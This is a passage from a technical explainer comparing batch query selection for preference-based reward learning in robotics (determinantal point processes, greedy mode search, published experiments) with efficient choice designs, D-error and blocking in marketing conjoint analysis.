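| b and c | 0.07 | 0.44 | 44% |

The arrows for a and b are the two longest, but they span a small area because they are only 16 degrees apart. The arrows for a and c are 88 degrees apart. An ordinary DPP with the same kernel would return fewer than two queries about three times out of four, which is why fixing the size matters.

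The preference for a and c depends on the parameters, but is not very sensitive to them. If σ fell below about 0.16, a and b would be different enough under the kernel for their higher scores to make them the preferred pair. Raising γ above about 4.2 would have the same effect.

### Finding the most probable batch

Biyik and colleagues look for the mode of the k-DPP, the batch with the highest probability, instead of drawing a batch at random. In the example, a random draw would include both a and b 7% of the time. The mode is also faster to approximate than a random draw.

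Finding the mode exactly is NP-hard, so they build the batch greedily. The algorithm starts with the query that has the largest diagonal entry, then repeatedly adds whichever query makes the determinant of the enlarged batch largest. In the example it takes a first. Adding b would bring the determinant to 0.07 and adding c would bring it to 0.49, so it adds c. (This is not the cruder "greedy selection" of the previous section.)

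Using the mode also makes α unnecessary as a separate parameter. Raising every determinant to the same positive power changes the probabilities but not their order, so the largest stays the largest at every step, and only the exponent γ/α on the scores matters. The published algorithm writes this exponent as γ, which amounts to setting α to 1. Biyik and colleagues present having one less parameter to choose as an advantage of the greedy method, but it holds for the mode however one finds it. One needs to choose α and γ separately only when sampling batches at random.

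Greedy search has a weak guarantee. The best possible determinant is at most k^O(k) times the one it finds, where O(k) is some constant multiple of k. A convex relaxation improves the factor to e^k. For a batch of ten, that is still about 22,000, but the determinant multiplies the contributions of all the queries, so the factor per query is only e, or about 2.7. For comparison, the choice between b and c in the example changes the determinant by a factor of seven. There is little room for improvement, because no efficient algorithm can guarantee a factor better than 2^(ck), for some constant c above zero.

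Bıyık, Anari and colleagues reach the e^k guarantee with an algorithm of their own, called maximum coordinate rounding. It first allows fractional batches, in which query i has an amount vᵢ of zero or more and the amounts add up to k. It then maximises the logarithm of

g(v) = Σ det(L_A) · (product of vᵢ over the queries in A),

where the sum runs over all batches of size k. This logarithm is concave, so a search cannot get stuck on a local peak. In practice the algorithm samples batches from the DPP, raises the amounts of the queries that come up, rescales the total to k and repeats. Once the amounts have settled, it puts the query with the largest amount into the batch and solves the same problem again for the remaining k − 1 places. Each placement loses a factor of at most e, and hence e^k overall.

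They compared the two algorithms on 200 random points in a square, with 100 runs each for batches of three and batches of 20. Maximum coordinate rounding matched or exceeded greedy search's determinant in 93% of the runs with batches of three and 97% of those with batches of 20. All queries had the same score, so the test shows how well the algorithms spread points out but not how well they trade spread against informativeness.

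The authors still used greedy search in their main experiments because the better algorithm is much slower for large batches. They did not test whether a larger determinant speeds up reward learning, which would be worth knowing because the determinant is only a stand-in for the information in the batch.

### The same question in reverse

Like successive elimination, a DPP with the Gaussian kernel can repeat a question with its options swapped. Neither DPP paper discusses this flaw, but it follows from their formula. Query d from the previous section, with feature difference (−0.95, 0) and a score of 0.97, is nearly the reverse of query a. The similarity between the two is only about 0.0005, so the determinant for the pair is 0.94. If d were the exact reverse of a, at (−1, 0) and with the same score as a, the determinant would be about 1.0.

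The determinant for a and c is only 0.49, so with d in the pool, the most probable batch contains two queries about speed and none about distance.

The arrows for a and d point in opposite directions in feature space, so they lie on a single line and span no area. The error arises because the Gaussian kernel maps them to its own abstract space, where any two queries that are far apart are nearly at right angles.

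One could avoid the problem by using the feature differences themselves as arrows, with S_ij = ψᵢ·ψⱼ. The trouble is that four features give a space with only four dimensions. Any five arrows in it span zero volume, so every batch of ten would have a determinant of zero. (Marketing researchers also use a determinant of feature differences, but they take it of the information matrix, which has one row per feature instead of one per query.)

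Fixing the order of the options in advance would only partly solve the problem. No such step appears in the papers or in the description of Bıyık and colleagues' APReL library, although the code could include one. For example, the feature differences (0.01, 1) and (−0.01, 1) represent almost the same question, but a program that always lists the faster car first would turn the second into (0.01, −1), increasing the distance between them from 0.02 to 2.

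The remedy for successive elimination, which used the smaller of ‖ψᵢ − ψⱼ‖ and ‖ψᵢ + ψⱼ‖ as the distance, is not safe in a DPP, because it can produce a kernel with negative determinants. Adding the two similarities together is safe:

S′_ij = exp(−‖ψᵢ − ψⱼ‖² / 2σ²) + exp(−‖ψᵢ + ψⱼ‖² / 2σ²)

Rescaling so that each query has a similarity of 1 with itself lowers the determinant for a and d from 0.94 to 0.01 and leaves the one for a and c at 0.49. The batch is then a and c again, and the rescaling takes almost no extra computation.

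It is unclear how much harm the flaw does in practice. If the pool contains both versions of a good query, both will probably make the shortlist. At worst, a batch of ten might cover only five different questions. With real people, a reversed repeat can help check whether they tend to pick whichever option comes first. But the simulated people in the experiments never made mistakes, so a repeat was almost entirely wasted on them.

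The published comparisons cannot resolve this, because the medoid rules and successive elimination use the same distance as the DPP and so have the same weakness. Counting the reversed near-duplicates in the batches or rerunning the experiments with S′ would be easy.

### The 2019 experiments

Most of the 2019 preprint is about classification, where a person labels single items instead of comparing two. One classification experiment compared random draws from the DPP with its mode. The task was to learn which of 1,000 points lay between two wavy curves, using 150 labels in batches of 15. Over 100 runs, the two versions had very similar accuracy and the mode took less time, so the authors used the mode from then on. On six real datasets, including reduced versions of two image datasets, the DPP method was among the best on four and competitive on the other two.

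The reward-learning experiments used four tasks: a simple linear system with six features, the driving simulator, the tossing robot, and a Fetch robot arm that had to reach an object without hitting an obstacle. The algorithm shortlisted 200 queries from a pool of 100,000, then chose ten of them. For each task, Bıyık and colleagues generated 200 random reward functions, used 100 of them to tune γ and tested the method on the other 100.

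After 30 queries (three batches), the DPP method had the best alignment metric on all four tasks. Its lead over each of the four older rules was statistically significant, except on the linear system, where successive elimination did about as well. Tuning γ could have given the DPP method an advantage, since the older rules have no γ. But the authors found that γ made little difference, so tuning probably didn't affect the outcome much.

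They also extended the convergence theorem for successive elimination to the DPP, on the grounds that greedy search always starts with the highest-scoring query. The extension therefore provides no further evidence about the value of diversity.

### Why γ could be zero

The tuned values of γ were 1 for the linear system and the tossing robot, 4 for the Fetch arm and 0 for the driving simulator. At γ = 0 every query has the same weight regardless of its score, so on the driving simulator the method chose ten queries from the shortlist for diversity alone. It still beat successive elimination, which uses the scores. The argument behind the theorem does not cover γ = 0, because the algorithm need not start with the best query.

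The shortlist may explain this. Before the DPP is applied, the algorithm discards the 99.8% of the pool with the lowest scores. The scores in this experiment measured volume removal, which cannot exceed 0.5, and the best 200 of 100,000 queries may all lie close to that limit. Suppose the lowest score on the shortlist is 0.48. A query with that score would have 8% less weight in the determinant than a query at the limit when γ = 1, and 28% less when γ = 4. A near-duplicate such as b loses 92% of its weight once a is in the batch. Differences in score would matter much less than differences in similarity, whatever the value of γ.

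The preprint doesn't report the range of scores, so this is only a plausible account, though it fits the finding that γ hardly mattered. The authors chose the values of γ by eye from slight differences between learning curves, so a 0 on one task and a 4 on another is weak evidence that the tasks differ. The shortlist seems to have accounted for most of the informativeness of the queries in these experiments, and the DPP's contribution was to spread them out better. That is a narrower role than balancing informativeness against diversity in a principled way, which is the main attraction of a DPP.

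A fairer test of the balance would leave out the shortlist, which Biyik and colleagues used in their experiments but describe as optional. For a pool of 500,000 queries, the full kernel would have 250 billion entries, but greedy search needs only the rows for the queries it has already chosen. A batch of ten would therefore require about five million similarities, which an ordinary computer could easily compute. Without the shortlist, γ would have to keep the algorithm from choosing unusual but uninformative queries, so its value would probably matter much more.

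### The 2024 experiments

The 2024 paper fixes γ at 1 for every task, so γ was not tuned separately for each one. Biyik and colleagues ran each method on 100 random reward functions per task, with six batches of ten queries, or nine batches on Lunar Lander, where there is more to learn.

They also added a competitor that aims at the real target, the joint mutual information of the whole batch. It uses simulated annealing, a random search that sometimes accepts a worse batch so as not to get stuck. The overall ranking was:

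1. DPP
2. Successive elimination
3. Simulated annealing
4. Boundary medoids
5. Medoids
6. Greedy selection

The statistics are sounder than in the 2018 study, because the authors compared the methods using a single number for each learning curve, the area under it. The DPP beat every other method at p < 0.005 on four of the five tasks. On the fifth, Lunar Lander, successive elimination came first.

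| Task | Features | Best method | DPP, seconds per query | Successive elimination, seconds per query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch | 4 | DPP | 3.36 | 3.67 |
| Driver | 4 | DPP | 2.89 | 3.23 |
| Tosser | 4 | DPP | 2.89 | 3.21 |
| Lunar Lander | 6 | Successive elimination | 3.04 | 3.36 |
| Swimmer | 3 | DPP | 2.89 | 3.22 |

The times are Biyik and colleagues' own measurements and include sampling the weights and scoring the pool. The DPP was about a third of a second faster per query than successive elimination, and at most 0.04 seconds slower than taking the ten highest scores. So the more elaborate mathematics adds almost no computing time.

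The methods below the top one don't always rank in the order listed. Simulated annealing did about as well as successive elimination on Driver and worse than boundary medoids on Swimmer, and medoids did no better than greedy selection on Lunar Lander. A low p-value over 100 paired runs doesn't mean the difference is large. The paper shows the gaps as curves but does not report how many fewer questions a person would have to answer with the DPP than with successive elimination.

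Simulated annealing probably came third because of the time limit, not because joint mutual information is a poor target. The search ran only as long as the slowest of the other methods, since a long search would defeat the purpose of batching, and the joint score of ten queries takes far longer to compute than a small determinant. The result shows that the DPP works better when only a few seconds are available, but not whether the batch with the largest determinant is also the most informative. The comparison did not include the greedy construction of Kirsch and colleagues, which adds queries one at a time by their joint score and would have been a stronger competitor.

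Lunar Lander has the most features of the five tasks, and the authors do not explain why the DPP lost there. The rule for σ may be one reason. If the queries on the shortlist are much further apart than σ, the kernel treats them as unrelated, and the determinant is roughly the product of their squared scores. The DPP then takes the ten highest scores, much like greedy selection. Successive elimination has no σ and always removes one of the closest pair, however far apart they are. Running Lunar Lander again with a few larger values of σ would test this explanation, which matters for anyone who wants to use the method with more than six features.

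### Time, batch size and other comparisons

Biyik and colleagues also compared the DPP with random queries and with a method that asks one question at a time. Besides the alignment metric, they used the log-likelihood of held-out answers, which measures how well the learned reward predicts choices that were not used to learn it. This addresses a weakness of the alignment metric, which treats all errors in the weights alike, even those that would never change a choice.

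Compared by computing time, the DPP method clearly did best over the first four minutes, probably because four minutes on Driver is enough to prepare about 83 queries in batches but only six or seven one at a time. Part of this gap again comes from the one-at-a-time method's continuous search, and the authors accept that with the same pool that method would learn more per query than the DPP.

On Driver they also varied the batch size, averaging over 100 runs, and found the expected trade-off between computing time and the number of queries. The shortlist grew with the batch, with twenty shortlisted queries for each query in the batch. The rule for σ also gives a smaller σ for a larger batch, since more points in the same box lie closer together. The experiment therefore shows the combined effect of batch size and these adjustments, which is what a user of the method would get.

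### How far the results carry over to people

All the evidence for the DPP on preference queries comes from simulated people. The learner's model allowed for mistaken answers, but the simulated people made none, and their preferences were exactly a weighted sum of the three to six features the learner used.

A person's errors could change the comparison in either direction. Near-duplicate queries help average out mistakes, so a rule that avoids them loses some of that benefit. But the highest-scoring queries may share whatever makes a choice confusing, in which case a more varied batch would contain fewer confusing queries. In the 2018 test with noisy answers, the distance-based rules still beat greedy selection, which is mildly encouraging, but the test did not include the DPP.

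The ten-person study reported in the 2024 paper is the one from 2018, in which successive elimination chose the questions, so neither of the two papers tests the DPP method with human answers. The 2019 preprint suggests tuning the method on random simulated reward functions and then using the chosen settings with real people, which is a sensible way to prepare for such a test. For a first test, it would be enough to give half of the participants batches from the DPP and the other half batches from successive elimination, and to compare how well the learned rewards predict answers not used in training.

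## Efficient choice designs in marketing

Marketing researchers also use a determinant to choose batches of preference queries, but theirs measures how precisely they could estimate the weights from the answers. They work in batches because, in an ordinary survey, they have to choose all the questions before they get any answers.

In choice-based conjoint analysis, also called a discrete choice experiment, a researcher describes a product by its attributes, such as price or colour, and gives each attribute a few possible levels. A profile is a product with one level for each attribute. Respondents see a few profiles side by side, called a choice set, and pick the one they like best. A choice set with two profiles is a preference query.

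*A comparison of partial profile designs for discrete choice experiments* (Kessels, Jones and Goos, 2012) describes an example from the developers of JMP, a statistics program, who wanted to know how users like their graphs to look. They studied seven attributes. The background colour of the report had four levels, and the other six attributes, such as whether the graph had a frame on two sides or all four, had two each. That gives 4 × 2⁶ = 256 possible displays and 32,640 possible pairs. The team selected 120 pairs and showed 15 of them to each respondent.

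Levels such as colours are not numbers, so the analyst has to code them. An attribute with L levels needs L − 1 weights, because only differences between levels affect a choice. The JMP experiment therefore had nine weights, which marketing researchers call part-worths. As in the robotics experiments, the value of a profile is a weighted sum w·φ, and the multinomial logit model gives the probability that a respondent picks profile j from a choice set:

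P(j) = exp(w·φⱼ) / Σₜ exp(w·φₜ)

The sum runs over all profiles in the set. With two profiles, A and B, dividing the top and bottom by exp(w·φ(A)) turns this into 1 / (1 + exp(−w·ψ)), the logistic model from the first section. The basic model also assumes all respondents have the same weights.

### The information matrix and D-error

A good design makes the estimated weights precise. To predict the precision, we can look at how strongly the probability of the answers depends on w. Let y be 1 if the respondent picks A and 0 otherwise, and let p be the probability of A. The slope of the log-probability with respect to w is then (y − p)ψ. The Fisher information is the expected value of this slope multiplied by its own transpose. Since y has variance p(1 − p), one query contributes p(1 − p)ψψᵀ, and a batch contributes

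M = Σᵢ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) ψᵢψᵢᵀ

This is the information matrix, with one row and one column for each weight. With more than two profiles per choice set, each set contributes Σⱼ pⱼ(φⱼ − φ̄)(φⱼ − φ̄)ᵀ, where φ̄ is the average of the profiles weighted by their probabilities. Huber and Zwerina (1996) argue in *The Importance of Utility Balance in Efficient Choice Designs* that a proper measure of efficiency needs this centring and weighting.

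The inverse of M approximates the variances and covariances of the estimated weights. D-error condenses it into one number,

D-error = det(M⁻¹)^(1/d),

where d is the number of weights. Minimising it minimises the volume of the confidence region around the estimates, as *Construction of Heterogeneous Conjoint Choice Designs* explains. (That paper leaves out the root, which makes no difference to which design is best.) The root makes the number easier to interpret, because doubling the number of respondents halves the D-error.

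Queries a, b, c and d from the earlier sections have feature differences (1, 0), (0.9, 0.1), (0, 0.8) and (−0.95, 0). If all answers are equally likely, p(1 − p) is ¼ for each query. For a and c, M is then a diagonal matrix with entries 0.25 and 0.16. Its determinant is 0.04, so the D-error is √(1/0.04) = 5. The other batches work the same way:

| Batch | det(M) | D-error |
|---|---|---|
| a and c | 0.04 | 5 |
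| b and c | 0.0324 | 5.6 |
| a and b | 0.000625 | 40 |
| a and d | 0 | infinite |

By this measure, a batch of a and b needs eight times as many respondents as a batch of a and c. The batch of a and b is less precise only for the weight on distance. If 100 people answer both queries, the standard error of that weight is about 2.7 with a and b and 0.25 with a and c. The standard error of the weight on speed is 0.2 with either batch.

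The D-error for a and d is infinite because neither query gives any information about distance. Showing the faster car second in d makes no difference, since (−ψ)(−ψ)ᵀ = ψψᵀ. Using the information matrix therefore avoids a flaw in successive elimination and the Gaussian-kernel DPP, which can both choose the same question twice with its options swapped.

Units don't affect which design is chosen either. Measuring speed in kilometres per hour instead of metres per second multiplies the D-error of every design by the same constant, so the ranking stays the same. An alternative criterion, A-error, averages the variances of the weights. Those variances are in different units, so changing the units can change the ranking.

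D-error does not penalize repetition in itself. If a batch of four queries could include repeats, the batch drawn from a, b and c with the lowest D-error would contain a twice and c twice. A DPP with a Gaussian kernel assigns that batch a probability of zero.

### Four principles of a good choice set

Before computers could search for designs, researchers relied on rules of thumb. Huber and Zwerina discuss four:

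- Level balance: each level of an attribute appears equally often in the design.
- Orthogonality: the levels of different attributes vary independently of each other.
- Minimal overlap: profiles in the same choice set share as few levels as possible.
- Utility balance: profiles in the same choice set are about equally attractive.

Orthogonality and level balance come from older experiments in which people rate one product at a time. *Theoretical introduction to ExpertChoice* (Stephens, 2020) gives the example of a restaurant testing set menus made from three starters, six main courses and three desserts. There are 54 possible menus, but a suitable selection of 36 is enough. In a linear model, D-efficiency compares a design with a perfectly balanced and orthogonal one of the same size. The 36 menus reach 100% if each course contributes separately to how much people like the menu. If some starters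 go especially well with some main courses, the model needs extra weights for these combinations, and the efficiency of the same 36 menus falls to 97.2%. It falls to 96.0% if the extra weights are for combinations of starters and desserts instead. Because a design's efficiency depends on the model, the researcher has to choose the model first.

Minimal overlap matters because an attribute with the same level in both profiles has a feature difference of zero, so the answer gives no information about its weight. Utility balance matters because the information from an answer is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability that a respondent picks a given profile. If 90% of respondents would pick the same profile, this factor is 0.09 instead of 0.25, so the researcher needs 2.8 times as many answers for the same information.

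Utility balance cannot be the only aim, however, because it would allow a question with two identical options, as volume removal does in robotics. Minimal overlap rules out such questions.

Perfect balance also conflicts with a low D-error when the profiles differ. If every query had w·ψ = 0, then wᵀMw would be zero and the D-error would be infinite. For example, if there are two weights and both equal 1, the only perfectly balanced queries have feature differences that are multiples of (1, −1). People's answers to these queries can show that the two attributes matter equally, but not whether people care strongly about both or hardly at all. A marketing researcher needs to know this to predict how many people will buy a product. A robot that only has to find the best trajectory mostly needs the direction of w, so it has less reason to ask unbalanced questions.

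### Holding some attributes constant

Holding attributes constant within a pair reduces the information it provides, even when the design is perfectly balanced. In each of its 120 pairs, the JMP team varied only three of the seven attributes. If all seven varied, every pair would contribute to the estimate of every weight. With three, each attribute varies in only 3/7 of the pairs, so when answers are equally likely, the information about a two-level attribute falls to about 43% of that level. Kessels and colleagues agree that such designs give less precise estimates if respondents do weigh up all the attributes.

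But respondents may not do so. If price varies in every question, someone who always buys the cheapest product will answer every question by price, and their answers will give almost no information about the other attributes. When price is the same in both profiles, this person has to choose based on another attribute. The JMP team's own reason was to keep the task manageable. Researchers disagree about how much the number of attributes matters. Some point out that shoppers cope easily with a supermarket aisle full of breakfast cereals, while others have found that long lists of attributes make people's choices noisier.

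A choice design specifies which attributes vary in each pair. When three of seven attributes vary in each pair, a set of seven pairs can be balanced exactly, so that every attribute varies in three pairs and every two attributes vary together in exactly one. This is impossible with 120 pairs, because each attribute would have to vary in 360/7, or about 51.4, of them. The JMP team used D-optimality to get as close as possible to this balance, and a Bayesian form of the same criterion to choose the levels.

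Robotics has the same problem if a person considers only one feature, such as whether the car crashes. In a pool of random trajectory pairs, almost every feature differs in every pair. An algorithm would learn more about such a person's other preferences if it looked for some pairs with equal crash risk, but neither mutual information nor D-error favors such pairs if the model assumes that people weigh every feature.

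### Swapping profiles until the error stops falling

The four principles conflict, so a designer has to trade them off. Huber and Zwerina's two methods start from a design that already satisfies the first three. Relabelling renames the levels of an attribute throughout the design, and swapping exchanges the levels of an attribute between profiles in the same choice set. For example, a respondent can easily choose between two products if one is best on both attributes and the other is worst on both. Swapping their levels on one attribute makes each product better on one attribute and worse on the other.

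Zwerina, Huber and Kuhfeld (1996) developed a more general method, which minimises D-error directly. According to *Comparing algorithms and criteria for designing Bayesian conjoint choice experiments*, they adapted an existing procedure, the modified Fedorov exchange algorithm, to the multinomial logit model. SAS, a software company, distributes a program called the %ChoicEff macro that works in much the same way:

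1. The researcher supplies a list of candidate profiles and a guess at the weights.
2. The program starts with a random design, or one that the researcher supplies.
3. It takes each profile in the design in turn, tries every candidate in its place, and makes the swaps that increase efficiency.
4. It repeats step 3 until efficiency stops improving.
5. It starts again from other designs and keeps the best result.

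The restarts are necessary because the search can end in a design that no single swap improves, even though a very different design would be better.

A small case shows how the search deals with the four principles. Suppose a product has two attributes, each with levels 0, 1 and 2, so there are nine candidate profiles. The researcher guesses that both weights are 1 and wants two queries. From a poor starting design, the algorithm proceeds like this:

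| Step | First query | Second query | D-error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (2, 0) or (0, 0) | (2, 1) or (0, 0) | 7.26 |
| First swap | (0, 2) or (0, 0) | (2, 1) or (0, 0) | 3.63 |
| Second swap | (0, 2) or (2, 0) | (2, 1) or (0, 0) | 1.57 |
| Third swap | (0, 2) or (2, 0) | (1, 1) or (0, 0) | 1.54 |

The first swap makes the two queries cover different things. The second makes the first query perfectly balanced and removes its overlap. The third brings the second query somewhat closer to balance. No further swap helps, and this case is small enough to check that no other pair of queries does better, though a few do equally well.

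The final design still contains a question with an obvious answer, because (1, 1) is better than (0, 0) on both attributes. This question measures how large the weights are, which the balanced query cannot do. Under the model, 88% of respondents would pick the better product, and the share who don't indicates how noisy people's choices are. Real people may hardly ever choose the worse product, which would make the question less useful than its D-error suggests. A designer might reasonably exclude such pairs from the search.

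### When the guess is wrong

The design depends on a guess at the weights, which the survey is supposed to find out. One way to avoid guessing is to set all the weights to zero, so that every answer has the same probability and utility balance no longer matters. Stephens recommends this for researchers with no prior knowledge. In the nine-profile example, it gives a design in which the profiles differ as much as possible: (2, 2) or (0, 0), and (2, 0) or (0, 2). But if both weights are really 1, 98% of respondents give the same answer to the first question, and the D-error is 1.88. The design based on the correct guess has a D-error of 1.54, so it needs 18% fewer respondents.

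This is within the range that Huber and Zwerina found. They applied their methods to five choice designs and reduced the number of respondents needed by 10% to 50%. The gains shrank but were still substantial when they used guesses that were badly wrong.

A guess with the wrong sign, however, can be worse than no guess. Suppose the second weight in the example is really −1, so respondents prefer less of the second attribute, not more. The first query, which the designer thought exactly balanced, then has an obvious answer. The D-error of the tuned design rises to 3.76, while that of the design for zero weights stays at 1.88. The sign is hardly in doubt for an attribute like price, but it may well be for one like the style of a graph's frame.

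Sándor and Wedel (2001), in *Designing Conjoint Choice Experiments Using Managers' Prior Beliefs*, replaced the single guess with a probability distribution. They asked managers what weights they expected and how sure they were, and then optimised the design over the whole distribution. A common way to do this is to minimise the average D-error:

average D-error = ∫ D-error(w) · π(w) dw,

where π is the prior distribution of the weights. In Sándor and Wedel's application, the Bayesian design lowered the standard errors by 30% to 50%. Since the standard error falls with the square root of the number of respondents, that is worth as much as roughly two to four times as many people.

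In the nine-profile example, suppose the researcher is 90% sure that the weights are (1, 1) but gives a 10% chance to (1, −1). All three designs below include the query (2, 0) or (0, 2), so the table lists only the other query:

| Design made for | Other query | D-error if w = (1, 1) | D-error if w = (1, −1) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero weights | (2, 2) or (0, 0) | 1.88 | 1.88 | 1.88 |
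| A single guess, (1, 1) | (1, 1) or (0, 0) | 1.54 | 3.76 | 1.76 |
| The 90–10 prior | (2, 1) or (0, 0) | 1.57 | 2.83 | 1.69 |

The Bayesian design is only slightly less efficient than a design based on a single guess if the main guess is right, and it loses less efficiency if that guess is wrong. But it protects only against errors that the prior allows for. If managers were certain of the wrong sign, the Bayesian design would be the same as the one based on a single guess.

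The example also helps clarify a dispute that Stephens describes. Supporters of "D-optimal" designs maximise the differences between profiles, while supporters of "D-efficient" designs minimise the expected error of the estimates. Later work showed that D-optimal designs are a special case of D-efficient designs. Both sides minimise D-error, but supporters of D-optimal designs assume that the weights are zero. Kessels and colleagues report another objection, that maximising differences can let a dominant attribute decide every choice.

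### The link to determinantal point processes

The determinant in D-error is closely related to the one in a DPP, although its matrix has one row per weight instead of one per query. Let Ψ be the matrix whose rows ψᵢ are the feature differences of the queries in a batch. If all answers are equally likely, M = ¼ΨᵀΨ. A DPP with a linear kernel, which measures similarity by the dot product ψᵢ·ψⱼ, selects the batch with probability proportional to det(ΨΨᵀ), the squared volume that the ψ vectors span.

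When there are as many queries as weights, both det(ΨᵀΨ) and det(ΨΨᵀ) equal det(Ψ)². This value is 0.64 for a and c, the squared area of a rectangle with sides 1 and 0.8, and 0.01 for a and b. So the most probable batch under the linear DPP is the one with the lowest D-error.

With any other number of queries, one of the two determinants is zero. A linear DPP rules out any batch of ten queries about four features, although such a batch may have an excellent D-error. Two queries about four features have a positive area but an infinite D-error. Adding an identity matrix I of the right size removes the difficulty, because

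det(I + ΨΨᵀ) = det(I + ΨᵀΨ)

holds for any number of queries and features. On the right, I acts as prior information about each weight, and ΨᵀΨ is the information from the queries. On the left is the determinant of a DPP kernel that has 1 added to every diagonal entry. Maximising one is the same as maximising the other.

For two queries, the determinant is 1 plus the two squared lengths plus the squared area. That gives 3.28 for a and c, 2.90 for a and d, and 2.83 for a and b. The pair a and d scores higher than a and b, even though it repeats the same question, because two noisy answers about speed are better than one and, with only two answers, b provides very little information about distance.

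The area matters more when there are more respondents. If 100 people answer each query and the prior variance of each weight is 1, the information matrix ΨᵀΨ is multiplied by 25. The determinants are then 442 for a and c, 53 for a and b, and 49 for a and d. The weak information that b provides about distance now makes a difference, although a and c still have by far the largest determinant.

Unlike the Gaussian kernel, this one treats a query and its reverse as the same question. It can also handle batches larger than the number of features. Bıyık and colleagues come close to it when they mention dot products between feature vectors of length 1 as a measure of similarity, but they used the Gaussian kernel in their experiments, as did Biyik and colleagues.

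With the Gaussian kernel, the determinant no longer corresponds to D-error, because it measures volume in the kernel's abstract space, not in the space of the weights. The kernel implies a different model, in which a person's preference for the first option can be any smooth function of ψ. That model does not require the preference to reverse when the options are swapped, so a and d count as separate questions. The Gaussian kernel has an advantage when the true reward is not a weighted sum of the features, because queries spread across feature space could reveal a curve that a linear model would miss. In the robotics simulations, however, the true reward was always a weighted sum.

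The DPP also differs in multiplying similarity by an informativeness score that the designer supplies. The information matrix already accounts for informativeness through the length of ψ and the factor p(1 − p), so it has no γ to tune.

### Shared ideas and separate origins

Marketing researchers and roboticists both look for questions with uncertain answers, and their scores are more alike than they appear. If the learner is already fairly sure of the weights, the mutual information between one answer and the weights is approximately

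½ · p(1 − p) · ψᵀΣψ,

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the weights. (The unit here is the nat, about 1.44 bits.) Adding the same query to a design raises log det(M) by log(1 + p(1 − p)ψᵀM⁻¹ψ). Since M⁻¹ approximates Σ, half of that increase is about the same as the mutual information, as long as both are small. Both measures favour a query with a near even split of answers, provided that the learner is still unsure of the difference in reward. Early in learning, when the distribution over weights is wide, this approximation fails and the two can prefer different queries.

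Both fields also use prior distributions. Sándor and Wedel use theirs once, to design a fixed survey, whereas the robotics methods update the distribution after every batch. But marketing has adaptive methods too. Toubia, Hauser and Garcia (2007) gave a Bayesian form to a method that tracks the region of weights consistent with a respondent's answers so far and chooses questions to shrink it. The Bayesian form allows for prior information and mistaken answers. They tested it in several countries, with each respondent completing two conjoint tasks. Volume removal, which appeared in robotics ten years later, closely resembles this method.

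Choosing questions based on earlier answers can bias the estimated weights. *The Impact of Utility Balance and Endogeneity in Conjoint Analysis* (2004) examines questions that ask how strongly a person prefers one product to another. In a simple case with two features, it proves that choosing each question for utility balance based on earlier answers makes the estimated weights too large, and proportionally more so for small weights. This happens because errors in the early answers influence the later questions. A survey with fixed questions avoids this problem. In the batch methods from robotics, every batch after the first also depends on earlier answers, but the Bayesian updates take those answers into account, so the resulting distribution over weights remains valid if the model of how people answer is correct. If that model is wrong, a similar bias could occur.

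Bıyık and colleagues draw random batches from a DPP with a procedure similar to the exchange algorithm. They start with a good batch, then repeatedly remove one item and insert another. If they made only the swaps that increase the determinant, this would become an exchange algorithm for finding the most probable batch. Adding it to their greedy search, which never removes a query once it is selected, would take little extra computation.

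Despite these similarities, the roboticists' reference lists give no evidence that they borrowed from marketing. Bıyık and Sadigh's 2018 paper, the 2019 preprint and the 2024 article cite none of the marketing work on choice designs. The closest work cited in the two later papers is a 1995 paper by Ko, Lee and Queyranne on maximum entropy sampling, an experimental design problem of choosing measurements whose covariance matrix has a large determinant. Both DPP papers cite it only to show that finding the most probable batch is NP-hard.

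Bıyık and Sadigh probably arrived at their method independently of the marketing research, because they came to DPPs through the similarity between successive elimination and the Matérn process, which keeps points apart. This route may also explain why they based their kernel on distance, the natural starting point for spreading points out, rather than on ψψᵀ, which would suit someone who wants precise weights. Indirect influence is still possible despite the missing citation, and both fields draw on the same older statistics of logit models and Bayesian inference.

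## Dividing a choice design into blocks for different respondents

A design with a low D-error often contains more questions than one person can answer carefully, so researchers split it into parts, called blocks, and give each respondent one. The JMP team, for example, showed each respondent only 15 of its 120 pairs. Several people usually answer each block, and the analyst pools all the answers to estimate the weights.

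Blocking is common. *Systematic review and validity assessment of methods used in discrete choice experiments* counts 27 blocked designs among 34 choice experiments with primary healthcare professionals. In a review of studies on health screening, *Methodology to derive preference for health screening programmes using discrete choice experiments*, the blocked studies had 650 participants on average, who completed 10 choice sets each, while those without blocks had 230, who completed 20 each. *Hierarchical Bayes Conjoint Analysis* describes a case in which using more people and shorter questionnaires does not reduce accuracy, as long as enough people answer each block. The analysis assumes that people answer equally well however long the questionnaire is, so if they get tired, the case for short questionnaires is stronger.

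### What the blocks have to balance

If different people answer different questions, the analyst can mistake a difference between people for a difference between attributes. Suppose everyone gives speed and distance equal weight, but the weights are (2, 2) in one group and (1, 1) in the other. The first group answers only query a, which is about speed, and the second answers only query c, which is about distance. The estimated weights are then 2 for speed and 1 for distance, which wrongly suggests that speed matters twice as much as distance. If both groups answer both queries, the estimated weights are equal, at about 1.4 each.

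Assigning people to blocks at random reduces such differences between groups, but some will remain by chance when each block has few respondents. It is safer to make the blocks alike, so that every group answers the same mixture of questions.

SAS's *The %MktBlock Macro* documents a program that does this. Its main example has 27 choice sets, which it splits into three blocks of nine. Six columns describe each choice set, and each column has three levels. We can read them as two products with three attributes each, the layout SAS uses in a second example. If we number the choice sets in the first block from 1 to 9, the levels are spread over them like this:

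| Column of the design | Sets with level 1 | Sets with level 2 | Sets with level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First product, attribute 1 | 3, 5, 9 | 1, 4, 6 | 2, 7, 8 |
| First product, attribute 2 | 1, 5, 7 | 2, 6, 9 | 3, 4, 8 |
| First product, attribute 3 | 2, 4, 5 | 1, 8, 9 | 3, 6, 7 |
| Second product, attribute 1 | 2, 6, 9 | 1, 5, 7 | 3, 4, 8 |
| Second product, attribute 2 | 1, 4, 6 | 3, 5, 9 | 2, 7, 8 |
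| Second product, attribute 3 | 1, 8, 9 | 2, 4, 5 | 3, 6, 7 |

In each of the three blocks, every level of every attribute appears in exactly three choice sets, so the block number is uncorrelated with every attribute of both products. The worst possible split would give one block all nine choice sets in which the first product has level 1 of the first attribute, another block those with level 2, and the third block those with level 3. Nobody could then distinguish that attribute's effect in the first product from a difference between the groups of respondents.

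There are about 38 billion ways to split 27 choice sets into three blocks of nine. The macro searches them much as the exchange algorithm searches for a design, but it swaps the block numbers of two choice sets instead of their contents. It treats the block number as another attribute and makes the swaps that raise D-efficiency. It tries five random starts by default, and the example uses 50.

A random block of nine would have three of each level in a given column only about 13% of the time, and there are six columns to balance.

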